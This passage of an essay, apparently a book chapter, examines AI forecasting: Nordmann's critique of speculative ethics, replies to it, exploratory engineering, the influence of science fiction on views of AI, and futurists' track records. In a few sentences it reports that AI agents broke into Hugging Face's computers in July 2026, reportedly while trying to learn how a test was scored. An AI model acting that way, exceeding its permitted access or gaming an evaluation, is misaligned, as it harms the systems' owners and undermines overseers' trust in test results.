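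If a consultant gives a client four possible futures, no outcome can prove the consultant wrong. Scenario planners answer that they are preparing managers for surprises, not predicting. That aim is reasonable, but it is hard to tell whether they achieve it, because nobody knows what the client would have decided without the exercise. Researchers can score the accuracy only of futurists who published definite claims.

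The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book-length forecast, puts much of the blame on audiences. He holds that people reward futurists for having status and discussing fashionable topics, and rarely check futurists' past predictions. If he is right, futurists gain little by being accurate, and fame is a poor guide to whose forecasts to trust.

Opponents of speculation have noticed the same thing. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, discusses graphs that extend Moore's law from computer chips to all technology. Historians of technology don't believe these graphs, but the public does, and Nordmann, a philosopher of science, thinks this is partly because they come from Ray Kurzweil, a successful inventor. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, complain that people have little incentive to check promises about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms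 and molecules, or to hold anyone accountable for them. Hanson wants people to speculate more carefully, while Nordmann and Rip want less speculation, so their agreement about the incentives is fairly good evidence that the problem is real.

Academics could have supplied some of the missing criticism, but few wanted to. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published a long analysis of the singularity, the idea that machines able to design better machines would set off runaway progress. He suggested that academics had avoided the subject because it seemed speculative, which he regretted because he thought the argument deserved serious study. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

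In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini also hold universities partly responsible. Historians and social scientists dismissed questions about very long-run technological change, especially when people in the technology industry asked them, so the debate went on without academic review. A subject's bad reputation can sustain itself this way. Careful people avoid the subject, the remaining work gets less criticism, and the poor quality of that work then seems to justify avoiding the subject. But some academics may have looked at the arguments and found them weak.

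### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann was writing about the ethics of nanotechnology, particularly claims that it would give people longer lives, new senses or direct links between brain and machine. He found the same faulty argument among both people who welcomed such a future and people who feared it.

One of his examples is an argument about ageing. It starts from a claim he accepts, that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. It concludes that anybody who doubts whether research can bring about immortality within some relevant period is complicit in murder. Nobody has offered evidence between these steps that research can stop ageing, so a question for a society that has the treatment becomes an accusation against people who live without it.

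In the general pattern, someone describes a technology that might be possible, then works out a consequence so serious that it seems to need attention now. They then demand that attention as though the technology were on its way. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional", because the speaker drops the "if" they started with.

Extrapolating a trend can hide the missing step. By 2006 completely paralysed patients could spell words on a screen by concentrating, at 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, up from 2 bits in 2002. The draft minutes of a workshop concluded that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020. But "a similar rate" is ambiguous. If patients gained another 38 bits a minute every four years, they would reach 173 bits a minute by 2020, or about 22 letters. If their speed multiplied by twenty every four years,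 they would reach 1.4 million bits a minute, far more than speech requires. Two measurements are not enough to establish whether progress would follow either curve.

Nordmann also doubted that this research was heading towards speech, because thoughts have meaning and scientists had not shown that they could find meanings in the brain. He was too pessimistic about the practical result. In 2023 two research teams reported in *Nature* that implants had turned patients' attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The implants pick up the movements that a patient tries to make, so the researchers did not have to find meanings in the brain, as Nordmann had thought they would. Dreyfus had made a similar mistake about translation.

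Another technique Nordmann criticizes is reversing the burden of proof, and his example is AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then led Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in 2006 that it was at least as unwarranted to assume that AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, as to assume the opposite. He argued that anyone who described the world of 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption, and that people should consider that intelligent machines might exist within fifty years. Nordmann objects that this treats two outcomes as equally probable merely because nobody is certain about either. He compares it to creationists' demand for equal standing for their doctrine because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

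Bostrom's wording invites this charge, but his conclusion requires much less than equal probability. A one-in-ten chance of human-level AI by the 2050s would have been enough reason to consider it. Nordmann's article also mentions a campaign to prepare the world for molecular manufacturing, in which machines would assemble products atom by atom and create global abundance, perhaps within 20 to 50 years. *Against nanoethics* uses his argument against this case. Both warnings had the same form, yet in 2026 Bostrom's looks far-sighted, while molecular manufacturing of that kind still does not exist. A reader in 2007 could not have told from the form of the argument which warning to take seriously. This is as much a problem for people who reject all such arguments as for people who accept them all.

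Nordmann also objects that ethical concern is "a scarce resource", so thinking about an incredible future takes time away from existing problems. He further argues that people cannot coherently imagine being fundamentally different from what they are, so questions about improved humans make no sense. This last objection hardly applies to forecasts of AGI, because people can ask whether a machine could do an accountant's job without imagining themselves as a different kind of being.

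Nordmann does not reject all concern about the future. He contrasts these scenarios with global warming, where people first made sure that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. Defenders of short timelines can say that they now do the same, since they have measurements of AI progress and argue about what to do next. That comparison is only partly fair to Nordmann, because physical models explain why carbon dioxide warms the planet, while METR's trend has no comparable theory behind it.

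### What deserves attention

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. She argued that people should direct their attention to wherever it will do the most good, and that whether a scenario is speculative matters little. Where attention does the most good depends on the stakes as well as the probability, so a bad enough outcome can be worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely. Roache also warned that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. If people refuse to speculate, they will still fund research and write laws, and those decisions will rest on unexamined assumptions about the future.

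Suppose one problem has a 50% chance of causing 100 units of harm, and a stranger one has a 1% chance of causing 10,000. Multiplying chance by harm gives 50 units for the first and 100 for the second, so by her reasoning the stranger problem deserves more attention, as long as thinking about it now would help as much.

The difficulty is justifying the 1% figure. If the chance can only be narrowed to between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, the expected harm lies between 100 units and 0.1 units, and the stranger problem could be anywhere from twice as important as the ordinary one to 1/500 as important. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) reports a general worry about calling such possibilities "risks", since a risk is normally a probability multiplied by an impact, and here the probabilities are unknown. But it also accepts that an unlikely scenario may deserve serious thought if its impact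 could be vast.

Nordmann and Rip reply that Roache and others overlook how attention to speculative questions leaves less for present ones. In 2003 a group in Toronto warned that ethics was falling behind nanotechnology. Six years later there was a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports, but Nordmann and Rip thought most of this work was too futuristic. Ethicists were discussing the privacy of thoughts that machines might one day read. Doctors were already treating Parkinson's disease by stimulating the brain with electrodes, which can also change a patient's mood and even personality, but ethicists who wrote about nanotechnology mostly ignored this.

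This is a good criticism of how ethicists spent their time, but it does not refute Roache. Her method already accounts for the loss from neglecting a pressing problem to study a remote one. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the probabilities, which neither can measure well.

Few critics want to ban all speculation. Nordmann and Rip say that ethics has always used hypothetical cases, and Nordmann does not object to imagined futures that help people think about what they value, provided nobody mistakes them for forecasts. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* goes further and argues that speculation can reveal values and questions that people would otherwise miss. Grunwald, who writes on the philosophy of technology, takes a middle position. He thinks speculation has a place as long as it is clear how much anyone knows, but he would call it exploratory philosophy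 and keep it separate from applied ethics, which guides decisions.

Nordmann also makes an exception for visions of the future that researchers use to justify currently funded work. He would examine these without first deciding whether they are plausible. AGI hardly met this test in 2007, but it clearly does now that companies that name AGI as their goal are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Nordmann would still ask why anyone should accept this particular promise now, rather than what the future will bring.

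### Rival theories of technological change

Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge cannot settle whether AGI will transform society, because the two sides, which they call transformationalists and sceptics, start from different philosophies of history. They divide each side into strong and weak versions. Strong transformationalists think radical change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is probable. Weak sceptics also make long-range predictions but expect slower growth. Strong sceptics think that nobody can usefully make such predictions, or that shorter-term ones should come first.

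Anyone who takes a position in this dispute has to answer three questions, at least implicitly. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would people recognise it? How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology? Will innovation speed up, stay steady or stagnate? Fisher and Severini think no scientific proof is available for any answer.

Their best illustration of the third question is a long quarrel between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used. Kurzweil accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off along an S-shaped curve, but he argues that a new technology takes over each time, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Modis replies that progress as a whole will also level off, because everything that grows under competition meets limits. Kurzweil says they disagree only about when this will happen. As with METR's trend, the existing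 data cannot show where a levelling off would begin.

Neither theory has a good record as a law of history. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal production into a general law of acceleration, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72%. Internet use in the United States has since reached about 92%. Modis had said his forecast was only notional, but the error shows how hard it is to estimate the ceiling of an S-curve while growth continues.

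Fisher and Severini cite a study in which economists found that the productivity of research may be halving about every 13 years. If so, a country would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep progress at the same pace. The finding counts against Kurzweil's general law, but not against the narrower claim that AI could do much of the extra research.

Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden because they have to defend machine intelligence, the constancy of history and exponential progress all at once. That is true of Kurzweil, but a forecaster who extends METR's measurements by three years needs only that one trend to continue. The paper dates from January 2025, two months before METR first published its time-horizon trend. Part of the disagreement can now be tested against evidence, although what a machine's test results show about its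 intelligence remains partly a philosophical question.

They also expect people who think AGI is inevitable to race to build it first, which would help make the belief true. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had already included such competition in his 1993 argument for the singularity. Fisher and Severini propose adding competition to the two mechanisms Chalmers described, which are increases in machines' intelligence and increases in their speed.

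The artist and researcher Dejan Grba is a harsher critic. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that nobody can say how close AGI is without a precise definition of intelligence. He adds that the arrival of AGI would be a unique event, so forecasters have no earlier cases to calibrate their predictions against. He concludes that most speculation about AI has no legitimate role in policy. Like Hanna and Bender, he thinks vague terms help those who profit from grand claims.

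Grba's point about unique events is weaker than it looks. Every election is unique too, but researchers can still check whether the events a forecaster called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. Long-range forecasts are hard to check mainly because the results take decades to collect. Grba's conclusion about policy also has a problem, because a government that makes no plans for AGI is still relying on a forecast that AGI will not arrive before its laws can catch up.

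Part of Grba's article is about the people involved, including Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor to effective altruism who went to prison for fraud, but his crimes are not evidence about when AGI will arrive. Grba's argument is stronger when he examines what speculation can lead people to propose. In a 2019 paper on technologies that could destroy civilisation, Bostrom described a system in which everyone would wear cameras and microphones and officials could order immediate intervention. This treats a danger that may never appear as a reason for surveillance that would certainly be harmful, which is much the same slide from "if" to "then" that Nordmann described. Grba still wants a wide range of people to examine ideas about the future openly and sceptically, while staying alert to real breakthroughs.

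### What physical law permits

K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology in the 1980s, defends a more disciplined form of speculation that he calls exploratory engineering. Exploratory engineers use only known physical laws to work out what people could build with better tools. They leave large margins for error and make no claim about when, or whether, anyone will build what they describe.

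Spaceflight shows how this works. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an analysis of how a rocket could leave the Earth. The central equation is:

Δv = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the speed a rocket can gain, u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. The rocket must therefore weigh about 8.5 times as much with fuel as without, so fuel and oxygen make up 88% of its launch mass. If the exhaust reached only 3.5 kilometres per second, the share would rise to 93%, which is harder but still feasible if the rocket drops its empty tanks on the way up.

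The calculation showed that chemical fuels could carry a machine into orbit, so anyone who called spaceflight physically impossible was wrong. It could not show whether engineers would manage to build the pumps, cool the engine or steer the rocket, or when spaceflight would happen. The first satellite went up 54 years later, after the Second World War and the Cold War had led governments to pay for large missiles, which no one could have predicted from the equation.

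Nordmann distinguishes between physical and technical possibility. Something is physically possible if it breaks no law of nature, and technically possible if people can build it. He complains that promoters of nanotechnology treat the two as the same. To support the distinction, he quotes the logician Alasdair Urquhart, whose example of something that exists only in mathematics is a machine that can pass for a person in conversation, as Turing's imitation game requires. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that, in five-minute conversations, people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. The distinction is still sound, but critics can misjudge what is technically possible as easily as promoters can.

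Exploratory engineering is less useful for AGI than for rockets. The human brain is good evidence that physical law permits general intelligence, although philosophers such as John Searle hold that something about biology may be essential. But nobody has an equation for calculating how much computing power general intelligence requires, or knows what software would produce it. An engineer can therefore argue that AGI is possible, but cannot yet produce a design and check it as Tsiolkovsky could for rockets.

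### Acting on a possibility without a date

The two sides disagree mainly about whether it makes sense to act on a claim that something is possible when nobody can say how soon or how likely it is. Roache and Drexler think it can make sense, while Nordmann wants evidence from the present first. Two cases in *Speculative Ethics*, by King, Whitaker and Jones, suggest that the answer depends on the action.

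The first example is the Human Genome Project, which spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. In 1999 its leader, Francis Collins, imagined a 23-year-old in 2010 who would take a set of genetic tests and receive drugs to prevent heart disease. Medicine had not reached that point by 2010. The early work on these questions was still useful, regardless of when personalised medicine arrived, because it helped people write guidelines and laws on matters such as whether employers and insurers may use genetic information.

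The other is "grey goo", a scenario from Drexler's 1986 book in which tiny machines copy themselves until they have consumed the world. It dominated the public image of nanotechnology for years, and researchers resented it. According to King and colleagues, it probably also distracted ethicists from more useful questions, such as whether the new materials were toxic. Drexler later wished he had never coined the term. By 2004 he had concluded that manufacturing at this scale did not need self-copying machines, so people could avoid the danger by banning them.

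A possibility without a date can therefore justify preparations that take little effort, take a long time, or would be useful anyway, but it less easily justifies those that require large sacrifices. Halting a line of research or changing careers because of AGI makes much more sense if AGI is likely within five years than if it is likely within fifty. There are also far more possible dangers than anyone can prepare for, and knowing only that each is possible gives no way to choose among them. To choose, even defenders of speculation need a probability and a period of years, which exploratory engineering deliberately leaves out.

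## What science fiction does to expectations about AI

Critics of AI forecasts often say that science fiction has determined which dangers people think of, which matters because nobody can prepare for all of them. They may mean that it shapes what the public imagines, influences what engineers try to build, or distorts forecasts. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, so a person can accept any one and reject the others.

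### What people can picture

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorts the hopes and fears that people attach to AI into four pairs.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: people live much longer | Inhumanity: they lose their identity |
| Ease: nobody has to work | Obsolescence: nobody is needed |
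| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns against them |

The two columns differ in whether people keep control. For example, robots that do all the work bring ease as long as people decide what the robots do and who benefits, but obsolescence if people lose that power.

A catalogue of this kind records what writers put into their works, so it cannot show what audiences believe or that modern fiction created the fears. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report on four workshops with more than 150 experts, traces the fears back much further. In Homer's *Iliad*, golden attendants with minds and voices serve the god Hephaestus. In another Greek legend, the bronze giant Talos patrols Crete and throws stones at invaders. Medieval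 rumour held that the scholar Roger Bacon had a bronze head that could answer any question, and such tales ended badly. Films may therefore repeat fears that people would have without them.

Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest for *Envisioning AI futures*, to find out how people use these stories. They interviewed half of them between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025. None of the students was taking a science or engineering degree or working in IT, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. Each described a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately said what they expected to happen. Asking separately is useful because someone can vividly imagine a robot war without expecting one.

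More than half of the students said that the bad future was easier to talk about than the good one. Many named *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and about a third used a title in place of a description, as though the interviewer would know the rest. Their good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with better healthcare, robots that wash the dishes and homes that respond to spoken commands. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap".

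Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said that it had not influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it unprompted. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

Few of the students treated the films as forecasts. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic, while most of the others thought it exaggerated real problems. They could easily picture a machine takeover, but they typically put such extreme scenarios 100 to 200 years away, beyond their own lifetimes. This counts against the view that films have persuaded the public that AGI is near.

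The study is weaker on causes, because Vicsek and Pinter define the gap as arising from the circulation of dystopian stories, which builds the explanation into the definition. People may find a bad future easier to describe whatever films they have seen, because a disaster is a single event, whereas a good society consists of many things that keep working. The Royal Society's report similarly says that writers struggle with utopias because a story in which nothing goes wrong is dull. To separate the two explanations, someone could ask the same questions about a technology that features in few films, such as batteries. If people still found bad futures easier to describe by the same margin, films could not be the main cause.

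The students in the later round relied less on films and more on their own use of AI, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Experience with chatbots is a likely reason. However, the two rounds involved different students, and news coverage of AI had changed between them. Sixty students in one city are also too few to represent the public.

### Experiments on "killer robots"

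Experiments test causes better than interviews do. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran an experiment on attitudes to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of frightening the public with images from films. Carpenter had already pointed out in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) that scholars often asserted a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely checked it against observations.

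Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, as they explain in Good Authority. They tested whether people objected more to autonomous weapons when they were called "killer robots". They also asked everyone which hit films and series they had seen from a list. Half answered this before giving their views on the weapons and half afterwards. If thinking about film robots makes people afraid, those who had just been reminded of them should have been more opposed. In the sample as a whole, neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect.

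People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted viewers. The link with viewing habits does not show that films cause opposition, since people may choose films that suit their existing worries. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, because the researchers decided who received it.

Sample size limits both results. If opinion is evenly divided, a comparison between two groups of 500 has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the survey could have missed a small effect on the general public. If one respondent in ten was a devoted viewer, the comparison among devoted viewers was between two groups of 50 and had a margin of about 20 points, so only a very large effect would stand out clearly.

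The experiment also tested the effect of a reminder of films, not of the films themselves. If nearly every American already connects armed robots with *The Terminator*, reminding them adds little. Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, wonders in a passage quoted by ICDS (2018) whether people would fear these weapons if James Cameron had never made the films. That can't be tested, but the reasons people give are some evidence. Few of Young and Carpenter's respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their fears in their own words. Most gave moral or tactical objections. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, another survey experiment with a large American sample, attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed that the weapons made more errors than human-controlled systems, a concern people could have without science fiction.

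Carpenter had concluded from an earlier survey that campaigners were drawing on an existing fear rather than creating one, although the name "killer robots" did seem to affect how the media covered them. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a wider review of the research, concludes that fiction gives people a shared frame of reference for AI, but that its effect on their opinions depends heavily on context. A few of the Budapest students had become more positive about AI because they thought the films were so unfair to it.

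### What engineers take from stories

Technology executives often mention science fiction. When Elon Musk's company xAI launched its chatbot Grok in November 2023, it said it had modelled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comedy about an electronic guidebook. The name comes from a novel by Robert Heinlein. When OpenAI introduced a new model for ChatGPT in May 2024, Sam Altman referred to *Her*, Spike Jonze's 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system. Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the operating system in the film, said Altman had asked her to be a voice of ChatGPT and she had declined.

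These examples suggest that fiction affects the names, voices and manners of products, but as anecdotes they do not show that it determined what the companies built. Grok has a humorous style, but it is a language model of the same general type as its competitors. Apple launched its talking assistant Siri in 2011, two years before *Her*, and Jonze has said the idea for his film came from an online chat program he found in the early 2000s.

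AI researchers have also influenced science fiction. Stanley Kubrick consulted Minsky and I. J. Good when he made *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so the 1968 film partly reflected AI researchers' own expectations. A forecast may therefore resemble a film because the film drew on forecasters' ideas.

In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Beth Singler, who studies ideas about AI, says that most stories about AI are written by and for young white men, and that this "directly influences AI researchers and the research they do". This influence is plausible, but testing for it would require comparing researchers who grew up with these stories to similar researchers who did not.

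Today's AI systems resemble the machines in science fiction less than they would if engineers had simply copied the stories. Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, scored stories on how well they matched the way AI was built, what it could do and how people came to use it. He found no work from before 2017 that clearly described the attention mechanism behind modern language models, or the progression within a few years from popular chatbots to systems that discover new mathematics. He gave his highest score, 65 out of 100, to Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), in which a company's employees spend years teaching virtual creatures to talk. The scores are one reader's judgement, but they fit the view that fiction has influenced the aims of AI more than its methods.

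In an August 2026 interview with Kane, *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong*, the historian makes a different complaint. She thinks the people who build AI systems read a lot of science fiction but read it badly. Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* is about corporate-owned machines replacing governments that people have consented to. Writers have imagined such a world since the 1860s, nearly always as a nightmare. Her favourite example is E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which a woman lives in a cell where the Machine provides everything. Her son urges her to come out, but she stays, and when the Machine breaks down everyone dies.

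It is hard to prove that someone has misread a story. An engineer may understand Forster's warning and still believe that a better machine would not break down. Lepore's own history also traces libertarian ideas, such as those in a 1996 manifesto that rejected laws in cyberspace, from the internet into AI. If those ideas explain how the industry behaves, misread novels may explain very little.

Ed Finn, director of the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, shares Lepore's complaint. In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Finn (2026) finds it hard to understand how technologists can treat *The Terminator*, or even *Her*, as something to aim for. He mentions AI researchers' nervous jokes about creating Skynet, the military computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. But people also joke about what frightens them,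 so these jokes are poor evidence that anybody admires Skynet.

Finn's other argument is easier to test. Language models learn from huge collections of text that include stories about AI, so he thinks these stories affect what AI becomes. Users can get a model to play different characters, though a model that plays a villain on request will not necessarily act like one at other times. Anthropic has trained some models on invented stories in which AI assistants give sound advice in morally difficult situations. A developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with such stories and one without, and compare how they behave. Fiction could affect AI systems in this way even if no engineer had ever acted on a novel, but knowing this would be little help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

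### How stories get into forecasts

When Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to introduce people to the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time they replied by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that they treated the films as historical precedents. If he suggested that someone might build a very intelligent machine, they would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He did not think they believed the films, because people who had seen the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story.

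Real precedents are evidence because their causes may operate again. Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction the same way, although its events happen because a writer chose them. Someone had cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a reason to doubt that connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending a fictional person's abilities.

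Stories also affect which question people ask first. Yudkowsky explains this using bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If there are 1,024 equally likely futures, eight bits narrow them down to four and two more single out one, so most of the evidence is needed to get from 1,024 to four. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* treats one future in 1,024 as though it were already among the last four, without the eight bits of evidence needed to put it there.

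One of the Budapest students described something similar. *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* came to mind first, but on reflection she decided that the future would not be like those films. They gave her a starting point that she could correct. Yudkowsky feared a stronger effect. Psychologists had reported that a glimpse of a single word could sway people's estimates, and he worried that a two-hour film could sway them more. Young and Carpenter's results are a reason to doubt this, since merely reminding people of films did not measurably change the public's views.

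The stories that people remember are also a biased selection. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, although this may be much more probable than a heroic victory over an army of robots. Such a film would not be much fun to watch. According to the director Lana Wachowski, studios narrow the selection further by approving new films on the basis of past ones.

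Plots also need characters. Isabella Hermann, who coordinated a research group on responsibility and AI at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy, argued in HIIG's *Terminator won't save us* (2018) that science-fiction robots are really about people. She reads *The Terminator* as expressing a wish for a saviour and *Ex Machina* as a story of emancipation. In *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), she also reads *Ex Machina* as a film about suppression and deception. To play such parts, a machine has to be all-powerful, magical or mystical, whatever real software can do. The Royal Society's report adds that there is a practical reason for making machines look human, because film and television need bodies on screen and viewers identify easily with robots played by human actors.

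Science fiction's convention of portraying AI as a walking, talking android can make AGI seem further away than it is. Someone who expects an android will judge progress by robots, which still struggle with housework, and may overlook AI that has no body, such as the system that wrote most of Anthropic's new code in May 2026.

Brooks criticises Hollywood for changing one thing and leaving the rest of the world as it was. In *Bicentennial Man*, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man who is reading a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner*, the detective has to use a coin-operated pay phone to call a robot who is almost indistinguishable from a woman. Brooks thinks that people who fear hostile superintelligence make the same mistake. They imagine it arriving in today's world, but he argues that people would by then have lived with many less capable and less hostile machines and adapted to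 them.

Forecasters can easily make this error. Someone who predicts what a future AI could do to today's computer networks also has to consider that defenders may have used earlier AI systems to find and repair many of the flaws it would exploit.

However, Brooks's reassurance depends on how quickly the machines improve. Grumpy machines give people time to adapt only if people make the necessary changes to laws, habits and equipment before the belligerent ones arrive. Brooks himself says that factories take decades to change. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every few months, a far more capable system could arrive before much of the world has changed.

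Fiction can also make technology look less advanced than it will be. Brooks notes that in two *Star Trek* series made between 1986 and 1999, people in the far future still carried large files by hand because they could not send them over a network. The effect of fiction on a forecast therefore depends on the story and on what the forecaster takes from it, so moving all forecasts later, or all of them earlier, would not correct for it.

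### The machine that wakes up

Sudden awakening is one of the most familiar plot devices in stories about AI. In Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the authorities on the Moon keep adding memory and circuits to their central computer until it has more artificial neurons than a human brain has real ones. It wakes up, is named Mike and helps organise a revolution. Yu calls this "a threshold awakening, not scaling", because the novel has no series of larger and larger Mikes, each with new abilities.

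Real AI has developed through such a series. The time horizons METR measured grew about 180-fold in three years, through a succession of models. Even the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores took more than a year, and nobody has identified a moment when a system woke up.

The awakening also combines consciousness, general ability and independent aims, which can occur separately. Mike gains all three more or less together, and Skynet becomes hostile as well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026, nobody had shown that they were conscious or hated anyone. METR's investigators thought that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how a test was scored. Someone who expected danger to begin with an awakening would have overlooked these agents or mistaken the attack for an awakening.

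Moravec's forecasts, like Heinlein's threshold, tied human-level AI to the point where hardware matches the brain. The similarity doesn't show that Moravec took the idea from a novel, since the comparison between computers and brains is obvious, but both he and Heinlein took the software for granted.

Recursive self-improvement may also look like an AI awakening in fiction because it could cause very fast change. But forecasters should judge it by measurements such as METR's at Anthropic, whether or not it resembles a familiar film.

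The same novel contains a good guess about how AI would be trained. Mike cannot reliably tell which jokes are funny, so two people separately grade batches of jokes from his file of more than eleven thousand, and he works out the pattern from their answers. Companies now use human ratings to train chatbots. A reader in 1966 could not have told from the story that this idea would prove closer to reality than Mike's awakening.

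### When a warning sounds like a film

Resemblance to a story cannot show that a forecast is wrong, though people who call a forecast science fiction usually mean that it is. Writers would have produced stories about rebellious machines whether or not such machines were likely, because audiences enjoy these stories. Their existence should therefore not change an estimate of the danger. The resemblance matters only if the story is the forecaster's reason. Someone who expects a machine uprising because of *The Terminator* has no evidence for it. The film does not change the evidence available to someone who extrapolates from METR's measurements.

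The media researcher Jenny Kitzinger argued that scientists use science fiction as an alibi. She interviewed scientists and policymakers, analysed documents and studied the media. As Pintér summarises her argument, scientists blame frightening films for the public's worries about technology, and so can dismiss those worries without a proper debate. They also treat their own view of the future as the only factual one, and readily accept optimistic fiction when it inspires other scientists.

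Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI in the same way. Their interviews did not test this, but Dylan Matthews blamed his mistaken dismissal of AI in 2015 partly on a bias against anything that sounded like futurism. At least some people who warn about AI see *The Terminator* as an obstacle. Yudkowsky thought that forcing people to begin by refuting the film would be an effective way to skew a debate. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk had a Terminator in it. She regards the image as misleading because real AI systems have no malevolence or human intent.

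Hermann objects that fictional dangers distract people from existing ones. Her example is software that predicts crime from past police records. If the police used to concentrate on Black neighbourhoods, the software will send them there again. This was a problem in 2018 and needed attention whether or not AGI was near. But Hermann also wrote that thinking of AI as an uncontrollable force was only a distraction. That was itself a prediction about how serious control problems would become, and the break-in at Hugging Face has made it harder to defend.

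Frightening stories can also be useful. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought that fears about nuclear power had partly helped by encouraging researchers and engineers to make safety part of their working culture. The report also recommends a range of credible scenarios for public discussion when nobody knows how a technology will develop. Stories can lead readers to consider questions that a trend line would not. In Chiang's novella, the company that sells the virtual creatures collapses, the platform they live on becomes outdated, and their owners have to look for money to keep them running. Anyone who becomes attached to an AI companion could face the same problem, regardless of when AGI arrives.

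Vicsek and Pinter want people to have more detailed pictures of good futures too. They recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that could lead there. The Future of Life Institute has run contests for stories set in a plausible, positive 2045. Imagining a good future in detail may help a group notice choices that people would otherwise miss, though it does not show that such a future is likely.

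Fiction can widen people's thinking, but how much depends on which stories they know. The Budapest students mostly mentioned well-known films and series, such as *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*, while the top five works in Yu's ranking were three novels, a novella and a short story. Yudkowsky worried most that other people's imagined futures would stop readers from imagining their own. This is most likely to happen when everyone borrows from the same few films.

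## How accurate long-range futurists have been

Science-fiction writers have also made predictions in essays and interviews, and enough time has passed to check many of them. This is one way to answer the economist Tyler Cowen's question, "how good were past thinkers at predicting the future?" Cowen warned against choosing thinkers who are famous because they got some big things right. In 2022 two people tried to avoid that mistake when scoring old predictions, and they reached opposite conclusions. One found that three novelists had been right between a third and a half of the time, and called this fine. The other found that well-known futurists had been right at most a tenth of the time.

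### Three novelists

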